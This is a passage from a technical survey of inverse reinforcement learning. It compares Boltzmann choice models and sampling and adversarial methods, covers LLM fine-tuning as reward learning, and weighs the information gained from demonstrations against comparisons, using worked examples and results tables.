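The gap affects what a learner infers. If people go left half the time, the action-level model implies that the left path is worth exactly as much as each path on the right. The trajectory-level model implies that it is worth 2.2 more (the natural logarithm of 9), because the left path must be as likely as the nine paths on the right combined.

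Ziebart and colleagues argue against the action-level model with a map of three equally good paths from A to B. One path leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road before they fork. The action-level model gives the separate path a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. The same paths can get different probabilities on the trip back from B to A, because the roads fork in different places. In general, a path competes only with others that branch off at the same junction, so paths with equal rewards can get unequal probabilities, and the best policy need not be the most probable one. Researchers in sequence labelling call this problem label bias.

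They also compared the models on real trips. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The learner described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. It then had to predict the routes of 7,403 unseen trips from their start and end points.

| Model | Share of distance matching the real route | Trips with at least a 90% match | Average log probability |
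| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-level | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Trajectory-level | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The trajectory-level model did significantly better on each measure, though by only a point or two in how well its routes matched. The gap in log probability looks more impressive, but part of it may arise because Ziebart and colleagues, to save computing time, had the trajectory-level model spread its probability over a limited class of reasonably good paths. Excluding bad routes makes any model look better at predicting drivers.

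The economists' random shocks help to explain when each model is plausible. If she will have a fresh reason to favour one path or another when she reaches the second junction, having nine to pick from is valuable in itself. With independent Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the best of the nine is worth 0.9 + log 9, or about 3.1, on average, and a person who anticipates this goes right 89% of the time, as in the trajectory-level model. But if the nine paths are lanes through the same car park, whatever puts her off one will probably put her off all of them, so she gains almost nothing from the choice and 0.52 is more believable.

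Ramachandran and Amir include the normaliser in the probability of each action, but in the posterior they absorb it into an overall constant, although it depends on the reward function. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, but it raises every Q-value. With a discount of 0.9 and β = 1, adding 0.1 to every reward raises each Q-value by 1, which multiplies the unnormalised weight of that reward function by 2.7 for every action observed. More recent work, such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), keeps the normaliser in the likelihood.

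### Many trajectories that are nearly the same

The car park illustrates an objection to choice models of this kind that the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. Adding a copy of an option shouldn't make people much more likely to choose that kind of option, but in the Boltzmann model it does. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues argue in *LESS is More* (2020) that this is a serious problem for demonstrations, because trajectories are continuous. Almost any path has countless near-copies that differ from it by a centimetre, but the number varies by region. A path across open floor has many more than one that squeezes between two obstacles.

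Suppose that the gardener lays more paved paths beside C, all eight steps long and free of grass, and still walks C. The posterior for w = 4 was 0.73 when C was the only such path. It falls to 0.65 with two such paths and 0.51 with ten. As the number grows, the posterior returns to the prior, because each extra path adds the same amount to the normaliser for every w, and these additions eventually dominate it. This happens even though she has done nothing different and the new paths offered her nothing that C didn't. Bobu and colleagues call this under-learning. When a demonstration lies in a sparse region, the learner instead infers too much from it.

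An online study tested the underlying claim about people. One group saw two equally long ways round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, along with a bad path that served as an attention check. In that group, 47.5% chose left. A second group of 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right that were much like the original one there. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left would drop to 23%, but 41% went left, a statistically significant difference. Because the sample is small, true shares from about 25% to 57% would be compatible with the result. The study is therefore decent evidence that similar paths don't count fully as separate options, but only weak evidence that they don't count at all.

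Their remedy, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the amount of company it has:

P(τ | w) ∝ exp(R(τ; w)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

Here s(τ, τ′) is a similarity score that is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. The sum runs over all τ′, and the expression still needs normalising over τ. Ten identical paved paths then have the same total weight as one, and the posterior for w = 4 returns to 0.73. For the online study, this rule predicts 47.5% going left, the same as without the extra paths.

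The change fits easily into the maximum-entropy derivation. Jeon and colleagues define entropy relative to a base measure, which is a weighting of the options before reward is taken into account. Counting every trajectory once is one such weighting, and LESS amounts to using another. The maximum-entropy principle doesn't determine which to use, so someone has to decide what counts as a separate option.

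It is less clear whether LESS improves what a robot learns. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind of chooser, inference was better whenever the learner's model matched the way the simulated person chose, so LESS helps if people choose as it assumes and hurts if they don't. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a seven-jointed arm carrying a mug, and approximated the sum over trajectories with random samples. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent posteriors across different samples when each sample held 100 trajectories or fewer, and made no difference at 300 or more. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS gave less consistent posteriors than the alternative model. Nobody could measure whether more consistent posteriors were also more accurate, because the participants' true rewards were unknown.

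Deciding which trajectories are similar is also difficult. LESS measures similarity using the features the designer supplied, so two routes with the same length and amount of grass count as duplicates, even if only one passes the bakery.

### When outcomes are partly luck

In the courtyard, the demonstrator gets the route she chooses. If the dynamics are random, her trajectory depends on both her choices and chance, and the learner should draw conclusions only from her choices.

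In the action-level model, the full probability of a trajectory is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the demonstrator takes the action and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the environment then moves to state s′. As Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues note, the second factor doesn't depend on the reward, so it is the same for every candidate reward function and cancels in Bayes' rule. The learner still needs the dynamics to work out the Q-values. If it is also unsure of the dynamics, the factors no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust describe how economists keep them in the likelihood to estimate preferences and dynamics together.

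Randomness is harder to handle in the trajectory-level model. Ziebart and colleagues first consider fixing the outcome of every random event in advance, which makes the world deterministic, and then averaging over all possible sets of outcomes. That generally takes too much computation, so they assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and use an approximation that multiplies the exponentiated reward of a trajectory by the probabilities of the random events along it.

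When the assumption fails, the approximation makes people look risk-seeking. For example, a person might choose between a sure route that takes 6 steps and a shortcut through a gate that is open on half of all mornings. The shortcut takes 4 steps if the gate is open and 10 if she has to turn back. That is 7 steps on average, so she should usually avoid it, and the action-level model with β = 1 gives a 27% probability that she tries it. The approximate trajectory-level model gives the shortcut a weight of ½(e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹⁰) and the sure route a weight of e⁻⁶, which puts the probability at 79%. The exponential gives the good outcome so much weight that the bad one hardly counts, as if she could choose to find the gate open. If a learner with this model observed a sensible person taking the sure route every day, it would tend to attribute her choice to some special dislike of the shortcut.

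In 2010 Ziebart and co-authors published a causal version of the maximum-entropy model, in which each action can depend only on what has happened so far. It averages over random outcomes before exponentiating, so in this example it gives the same 27% as the action-level model. As in the original trajectory-level model, an action's probability still depends on the number of good ways to continue after it.

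### Several demonstrations

With more than one demonstration, nearly every method multiplies the likelihoods. If she walks C twice, this squares the likelihoods in the table and raises the posterior for w = 4 from 0.73 to 0.89. If she walks B once and C once, in either order, w = 1.5 has the highest posterior, at 0.59. The product can also combine different types of answer. If she walks B and then says she prefers C to A, the posterior for w = 1.5 is 0.72.

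Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the demonstrations are independent given the reward, meaning that if the learner knew w, seeing one demonstration wouldn't help it predict the next. Bıyık and colleagues state this as the assumption that a person doesn't consider her earlier demonstrations when she gives a new one. Ramachandran and Amir get independence from their assumption that the policy doesn't change.

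People easily violate the assumption that demonstrations are independent. Someone asked to cross the courtyard twice may repeat her first route out of habit, in which case the second walk provides no new evidence and the rise from 0.73 to 0.89 is spurious. Someone who wants to be helpful may instead take a different route to show that it is also acceptable.

Lasting circumstances that the learner can't see have the same effect. Suppose it rains all week and she takes C five days in a row to keep her shoes dry. Multiplying the five likelihoods puts the probability of w = 4 above 0.99, even though one wet week explains all five walks. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive to assume that such shocks are independent over time, and say economists do so mainly to keep the computation manageable. Methods that let the shocks persist from one choice to the next exist, but they are still burdensome to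 run.

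## Computing the reward when the trajectories cannot be listed

The courtyard has four routes, so its normaliser has four terms. With ten moves in four directions, the normaliser has over a million terms, and for a robot arm it has infinitely many. The action-level model needs only a short sum over the actions available in each state, but that sum contains Q-values, and computing them requires solving a planning problem. With γ = 0.99, repeatedly applying the Q-value equation takes about 460 sweeps through all the states to cut the error a hundredfold. Each candidate reward has its own Q-values, so a search may have to solve thousands of these planning problems.

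### A linear programme

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell avoid the planning by assuming that the learner knows the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every state, and that this policy is optimal. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from following her policy from there on. If the reward depends only on the state, the values of all the states are

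V = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

where R lists the reward of each state, P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under her policy, and I is the identity matrix. V is therefore a linear function of R. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the test for optimality: in every state, the action she takes must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. (The current state's reward is the same whichever action she takes, so it cancels.) This gives one linear inequality in R for each state and each alternative action.

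Many rewards satisfy all the inequalities. Ng and Russell choose the one that maximises the total margin by which her actions beat the second-best actions, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. They also cap the rewards, since doubling them would double the margin. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can solve the problem quickly as a linear programme.

If she walks B in the courtyard, w must again lie between 1 and 2. B beats A by 2w − 2 and beats C by 2 − w, so without the size penalty the smaller margin is largest at w = 4/3, where both are 2/3. The method returns only that number and doesn't indicate that 1.1 or 1.9 would also have fitted. At w = 4/3, A and C tie at −8, so if builders fence off B, the learned reward doesn't determine which detour to take.

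A few demonstrations don't reveal a whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls this case more common in practice than having the whole policy. Ng and Russell describe a version for it that uses sampled trajectories and a weighted sum of features. Each round finds weights under which the demonstrations score higher than every policy on a list, solves a planning problem to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list.

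### Sampling from the posterior

Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over rewards. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new reward with probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited rewards serve as a sample from the posterior.

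The walk uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so the denominator of Bayes' rule, which sums over all possible rewards, cancels. The walk still requires planning, which PolicyWalk reduces by keeping the best policy for the current reward. The Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward, so the algorithm can quickly check whether the old policy is still optimal after a small change to the reward. If it isn't, a few steps of replanning from the old policy are usually enough.

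Ramachandran and Amir prove that with N states and a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only as N² if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They say this is hardly a restriction, because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But with β fixed, shrinking the rewards makes the model's demonstrator choose more randomly. This flattens the posterior and makes it easier to sample, so the guarantee is weaker for a reliable demonstrator.

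A distribution is useful even if the robot must settle on one policy. The return from a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward. After she walks B, the posterior mean of w is 1.66. With the fence across B, the learner plans with that mean and sends the robot along C. The posterior also gives a 16% chance that w is 0, in which case A would have been four points better.

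When the policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, Ng and Russell's linear programme gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because the posterior often has several peaks, and the highest may be unrepresentative.

### Following the maximum-entropy gradient

Ziebart and colleagues' trajectory-level method looks for the single reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the likelihood. With β = 1, the logarithm of the likelihood is the trajectory's reward minus the logarithm of the normaliser. The derivative of the reward with respect to a weight is the total of that feature along the demonstrated trajectory. The derivative of the log normaliser is the average of the same total over all trajectories,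 each weighted by its probability under the current reward. So for each weight

gradient = demonstrated feature count − expected feature count

In the courtyard example, w is a penalty on grass cells, so its feature is minus the number of grass cells walked on. The learner raises w if the model's expected number of grass cells is higher than the number she walked on, and lowers w if it is smaller.

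Suppose she walks B, which crosses one cell of grass, and the learner starts at w = 0. The model then gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, so the expected amount of grass is

3 × 0.865 + 1 × 0.117 + 0 × 0.016 + 1 × 0.002 = 2.71

The gradient is −1 − (−2.71) = 1.71, and a step of that size takes w to 1.71. The expected number of grass cells is now 0.86, which is slightly too low, so the next step lowers w to 1.58 and the one after lowers it to 1.56. The expected and demonstrated counts then match, and the search stops.

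If she had walked C, the demonstrated count would be 0. The expected count is above 0 for every w, so the learner would keep raising w without limit. A prior or a cap on the weights prevents this. Like the linear programme, the method returns a single number, and that number is 1.56 whether she walks along B once or a hundred times.

Rawat and Rust credit Abbeel and Ng (2004) with showing why matching the counts is enough for imitation. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, two policies with the same average counts earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. But the counts have to match for every feature that affects the reward. The courtyard example fixed the penalty for each step and matched only the grass count, so the model's routes average 6.4 steps, while hers took 6.

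The gradient requires an average over all trajectories, but the learner can compute it without listing them. In a backward pass from the end of the task, it computes, for each state and time, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from there. Trajectories that reach the same cell at the same step share the rest of this calculation. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves and ten steps, the pass adds about 4,000 terms and gives exactly the same normaliser as a sum over the million or so move sequences. The learner uses these sums to calculate the probability of each move in each state, then uses those probabilities in a forward pass to calculate the expected number of visits to each cell.

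This works as long as the learner knows the dynamics and can list the states. The learner also has to repeat both passes after every change to the weights. An arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 10¹⁴ states, too many for even one pass.

Economists can avoid the repetition with a method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993 and that Rawat and Rust describe. It first estimates from the data how often people take each action in each state. Those frequencies already reflect people's planning, so with K features the method solves K + 1 systems of linear equations once and never plans again. Errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the reward. That is tolerable with thousands of observed choices, but after a handful of demonstrations, most states have no data from which to estimate the frequencies.

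### Sampling the choice set

When there are too many states to list, the learner can estimate the normaliser from a sample of trajectories, but the sample may miss the ones that matter. Suppose she walks B and the learner's sample contains B, C and D but not A. B is then the best route in the sample at w = 0, so the posterior for w = 0 rises from 0.16 to 0.54. The learner concludes that she probably doesn't mind grass, because its sample omits A, the grassy shortcut she declined. Nearly all random motions of a robot arm score badly, so a random sample of them is likely to miss the good ones.

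If the learner draws N trajectories from a known distribution q, it can correct for having drawn some kinds more often than others:

normaliser ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(β R(τ; w)) / q(τ)

This technique, importance sampling, gives the right answer on average for any q that assigns every trajectory a nonzero probability. But if q rarely produces high-reward trajectories, most estimates are too low and an occasional one is enormous. A good q draws trajectories roughly in proportion to their exponentiated reward, which requires knowing the reward the learner is trying to find.

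Robot planners partly solve this problem because they generate sensible motions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses one for tasks such as putting utensils into a pot upright in order of size. The learner can't list the candidate explanations either, so a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes candidates as short programs that turn a scene into goals and constraints. The planner scores how rational the demonstration would be under each program, and the vision-language model uses the scores to write better programs. The result is a weighted set of programs, and the robot runs the best one.

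Zandonati and colleagues estimate the normaliser by averaging the exponentiated scores of motions that the planner proposes. They don't divide by q, because they treat the planner's proposals as the base measure. The likelihood therefore depends on which motions the planner tends to propose. The method raised success rates by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three, compared with planning from a vision-language model without this scoring.

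Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, learns the sampler and the reward together. A neural network represents the reward, so nobody has to choose the features. The sampler is a policy, which the learner improves with a few rounds of reinforcement learning under the current reward. The learner then uses the policy's trajectories, with importance weights, to estimate the expected counts in the maximum-entropy gradient, updates the reward, and repeats. Because the weights correct for an imperfect sampler, the learner doesn't have to finish training the policy before each update. This makes the method practical for continuous control tasks, but it returns a single reward and needs many trial runs, usually in a simulator.

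### Adversarial training

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. In GAIL, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the person's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy learns by reinforcement to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the person's. Neither the discriminator nor the policy needs a formula for the dynamics.

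GAIL is good for imitation but doesn't produce a usable reward. Once the policy behaves exactly as the demonstrator does, the best discriminator gives every state-action pair a probability of one half, so its output no longer favours any action. Before that point, its output depends on how often the demonstrator and the policy reach each state, which depends on the dynamics of the training environment.

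Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, changes the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D is still one half everywhere when the policy matches hers, but now exp(f) must equal π(a | s), so f still scores her usual actions above her unusual ones. The two h terms are meant to absorb the value of moving from one state to another, and the learner keeps g as the reward. According to Rawat and Rust, g is the true reward up to a constant when the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the designer restricts g to the state as well. Otherwise, the separation between g and the h terms is only approximate.

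Fu and colleagues tested GAIL and adversarial IRL on a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The GAIL policy failed completely. The robot learned a new way to crawl when they retrained it with the reward from adversarial IRL.

### Bayesian methods that start from Q-values

All these ways of scaling up return one reward. Recent Bayesian work keeps the distribution and reduces the planning by reversing the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards takes one step, because the Q-value equation rearranges to

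r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

If an action has a Q-value of 5 and leads to a state where the best Q-value is 4, then with γ = 0.9 its reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes a set of Q-values, uses them directly in the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, and converts them into rewards to evaluate the prior. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, though leaving it out made little difference in practice. Because no step involves planning, ValueWalk can also compute the gradient of the posterior and use it to propose distant but plausible candidates, whereas PolicyWalk proposes only small random changes.

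The table gives the computing time in seconds per effective sample, a measure that corrects for the similarity between successive samples. The middle row shows a version of PolicyWalk that uses the same slope-following sampler as ValueWalk.

| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
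| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original. The better sampler makes it about 13 times as fast, and working in Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. But on three control tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL, a method Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes.

AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the posterior within a convenient family of distributions instead of drawing samples. But it learns only one estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, so it understates the uncertainty. The user has to choose a setting that controls how tightly AVRIL ties them. On one nine-state grid, a value of 0.5 left almost no uncertainty in eight states, while 0.1 returned little more than the prior.

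QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues described in August 2026, applies variational inference directly to the Q-values. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and the correlations between Q-values. The correlations matter because the demonstrations give information only about the differences between the Q-values in a state, not about their overall level. Training balances making the demonstrated actions probable against keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The Q-value equation includes a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that replaces it with a Gaussian of similar mean and variance.

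The main test used 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps each. It used ValueWalk as the reference for the true posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return of the resulting policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk | 88.8% of states | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% of states | 70.8 |
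| AVRIL | 52.1% of states | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals were thus about as wide as they should be. But the simulated demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational and QVIRL was given their β, an advantage it would not have with real demonstrators.

QVIRL also learned two Atari games from 20 demonstrations each, using only the pixels on the screen, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. Behaviour cloning scored 19.1 and 597. IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740, so QVIRL's distribution gave no advantage over a good single estimate for playing these games.

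It is also unclear how far to trust the distribution at this scale. On held-out demonstrations of Pong, QVIRL gave the expert's actions an average log probability of −2.09, far better than IQ-Learn's −12.43. If those are averages per action, guessing uniformly among Pong's six actions would have scored −1.79, better than either method.

### Written demonstrations and fine-tuning

People can also demonstrate in writing. A language model developer gives a person a prompt, such as a user's question, and asks her to write a good answer. Her answer is the trajectory. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, the state is the text so far, and the dynamics add each new token to the end.

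Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model to make the written answers as probable as possible, which is behaviour cloning. The normaliser can be computed because the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. But fine-tuning produces a policy, not a reward that a developer could inspect, use to choose between answers or optimise further.

Fine-tuning is nonetheless inverse reinforcement learning in a trivial sense, because any fine-tuned model has a reward that only restates its policy. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward log π(a | s) always explains a policy π perfectly under the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so with this reward no state is worth more than another, and the best plan is just to follow π.

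Two papers connect fine-tuning more closely to IRL. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fine-tuning objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which fits Q-values to demonstrations and derives the reward from them. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that one form of inverse Q-learning is the fine-tuning objective plus a term that keeps the values of successive steps consistent. Fine-tuning can therefore be interpreted as IRL if one treats the model's raw token scores as Q-values.

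*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses the implied reward to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning. It defines the reward of an answer as the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the pretrained one.

Fine-tuned models seem to improve when they are trained further on rewards recovered from those same models. Li and colleagues did this with token-level rewards, and the resulting models consistently beat the originals on tests of following instructions. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. With a penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by the exponentiated reward. If the reference is the pretrained model, that product is exactly the fine-tuned model. Any improvement must therefore come from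 how the training differs, for example because the model now practises on answers it generated itself, or because a weaker penalty pushes it further in the direction that fine-tuning had already taken.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) changes the fine-tuning itself, so that each update raises the probability of the expert's answer and lowers that of an answer the model has just generated. This is the maximum-entropy gradient again, with the model's own answers used to estimate the expected counts. The reward remains implicit in the model, so there is no need to train a second model.

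### Extracting a separate reward from written answers

Before surveying this field in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar trained a separate classifier to tell a fine-tuned model's answers from those it gave before fine-tuning. They used the classifier's score as a reward to pick the best of several answers. Later work trains the reward and the policy together.

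In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) study models that reason in writing before they answer. The demonstrations contain only the experts' answers. Computing the probability of an answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that might have led to it, another sum too long to compute. Cai and colleagues instead learn a reward for answers alone. The gradient they use to train it is the reward's gradient on expert answers minus its gradient on the policy's answers.

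In practice the reward comes from a critic, a language model that is given an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and must identify the expert's or call a tie. The critic is rewarded for correct identifications, and the policy is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. The same model serves as both critic and policy. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), general mathematics problems, and poetry. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's.

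| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | Learned critic | Automatic checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, 3 billion | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

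Models trained with the critic scored 6 to 19 points higher than fine-tuned models. Part of that gain comes from reasoning rather than from the reward, since the fine-tuned models learned to answer without reasoning first. The other methods are a fairer comparison because several of them also train the model to reason, and the critic's gain over them in mathematics is 4 to 8 points. Training with an automatic checker of the final answer still worked better wherever such a checker existed.

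Using the critic after training to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model also raised accuracy in mathematics, from 41.3% to 53.6%. But the training depends on a store of past answers that keeps the critic from forgetting. Without it, the same model scored 35.4%, no better than fine-tuning.

R-AIRL, a similar method from 2025, needs the experts' reasoning as well as their answers. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), like the method of Cai and colleagues, does not need the reasoning. It trains a judge that gives answers a continuous score.

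None of these critics produces a reward that a person can read. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) limits the reward to eight measurable features of an answer: its helpfulness and harmlessness as rated by another language model, its length, and the share of it devoted to each of several topics. A logistic classifier takes these features, their squares and their products as inputs and learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's output, and a person can see how much each feature contributes to it.

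Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment, half for adult readers and half for children. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often another model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
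| Extracted reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then extracted reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward | 73.8% | – |

With many demonstrations, using the extracted reward alone worked less well than fine-tuning, but using it after fine-tuning added almost 7 points. With few demonstrations, the reward alone did better than fine-tuning. A much larger model supplies the ratings, which gives the method information that fine-tuning lacks. But using those ratings directly as the reward made the fine-tuned model worse, so the gain depended on learning from the demonstrations how to combine the features.

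The reward was less useful for choosing among finished answers. The classifier scored a demonstration above an answer from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the classifier picked the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred its pick to a random one of the others only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar. The classifier had also learned what distinguishes one writer from another, which helps little when one model wrote every answer.

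## How much a demonstration tells compared with a comparison

In the courtyard with β = 1, a learner that sees her walk C becomes 73% sure that w is 4. If she says only that she prefers C to A, it becomes 61% sure. The learner has to choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison before it knows how she will answer, so it usually chooses by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about the reward.

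### Counting in bits

Entropy measures the learner's uncertainty about w, as it did in the maximum-entropy derivation. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. Three equally likely values of w have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Each route she might walk would leave the learner with a different amount of uncertainty.

| She walks | Probability of this answer | Uncertainty left (bits) | Fall (bits) |
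| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.350 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.246 | 1.22 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.005 | 1.22 | 0.36 |

The average fall, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, is 0.68 bits. As a formula, with H for entropy and c for the answer,

information gain = H(w) − Σ P(c) H(w | c)

The same quantity can be calculated from the other side:

information gain = H(c) − Σ P(w) H(c | w)

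The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what she will answer. The second is how unpredictable her answer would still be to someone who knew w. The demonstration gives 1.59 − 0.91 = 0.68 bits, and the most informative comparison, between A and C, gives 0.99 − 0.36 = 0.63 bits.

The second formula also shows why a two-way comparison can never give more than one bit. An answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most one bit, and the formula only subtracts from that. With K possible answers the limit is log₂ K bits, so a demonstration of ten moves, each in one of four directions, could in principle give 20 bits. But no answer can remove more uncertainty than the learner has, which is 1.58 bits in the courtyard.

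A ranking of K trajectories has K! possible answers, so it can carry more information than a choice of the best one, which has only K. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, found in simulation that rankings of three trajectories taught a learner as much as choices of the best of five. The two kinds of answer can carry similar amounts of information, at most 2.58 bits for the ranking and 2.32 bits for the choice.

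Subtracting the person's unpredictability helps the learner avoid questions that people can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned only that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but she couldn't tell the two apart. Under an older criterion, volume removal, the best questions are those whose answers the learner finds equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is among the best possible questions by that criterion. That question has zero information gain, because she is equally likely to give either answer whatever she wants. In their user studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier to answer. Merker and colleagues still used information gain in 2026, to direct comparisons towards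 trajectories that differ in the features the robot is unsure about.

Information gain is an average over possible answers, but a cautious learner might judge a query by its least helpful answer. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing feedback by its worst-case gain. The paper measures uncertainty differently, but applying its idea to entropy reverses the ranking in the courtyard example. The least helpful demonstration, B, removes 0.36 bits, while the comparison of A and C removes at least 0.55 bits whichever route she picks.

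### The advantage depends on how well she demonstrates

At β = 1, the demonstration is ahead by only 0.05 bits. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Demonstration (bits) | Best comparison (bits) | Routes compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.44 | A and C |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | A and C |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.91 | A and D |
| No errors | 1.58 | 0.92 | Several pairs |

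A person who never errs walks a different route for each value of w, so one demonstration is enough to identify w. A comparison can only separate one of the three values from the other two, which gives 0.92 bits. The demonstration's advantage shrinks as β falls and the person errs more often, and when β is below about 0.9 the comparison is more informative.

When people choose carelessly, a comparison gives more information than a demonstration because the learner picks the options. A and C differ by three cells of grass, so even a careless choice between them gives some information about w. A careless demonstrator spreads her choices over all four routes, including B and D, whose difference doesn't depend on w. As β approaches zero, both requests give almost no information, but the comparison gives 1.9 times as much as the demonstration.

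*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports the same reversal in simulations. Comparisons were more informative when β was low and demonstrations were more informative when it was high, even though β was the same for both kinds of answer. The paper concludes that always starting with demonstrations and then refining with comparisons is not good enough, and that the learner should estimate how reliably the person gives each kind of feedback.

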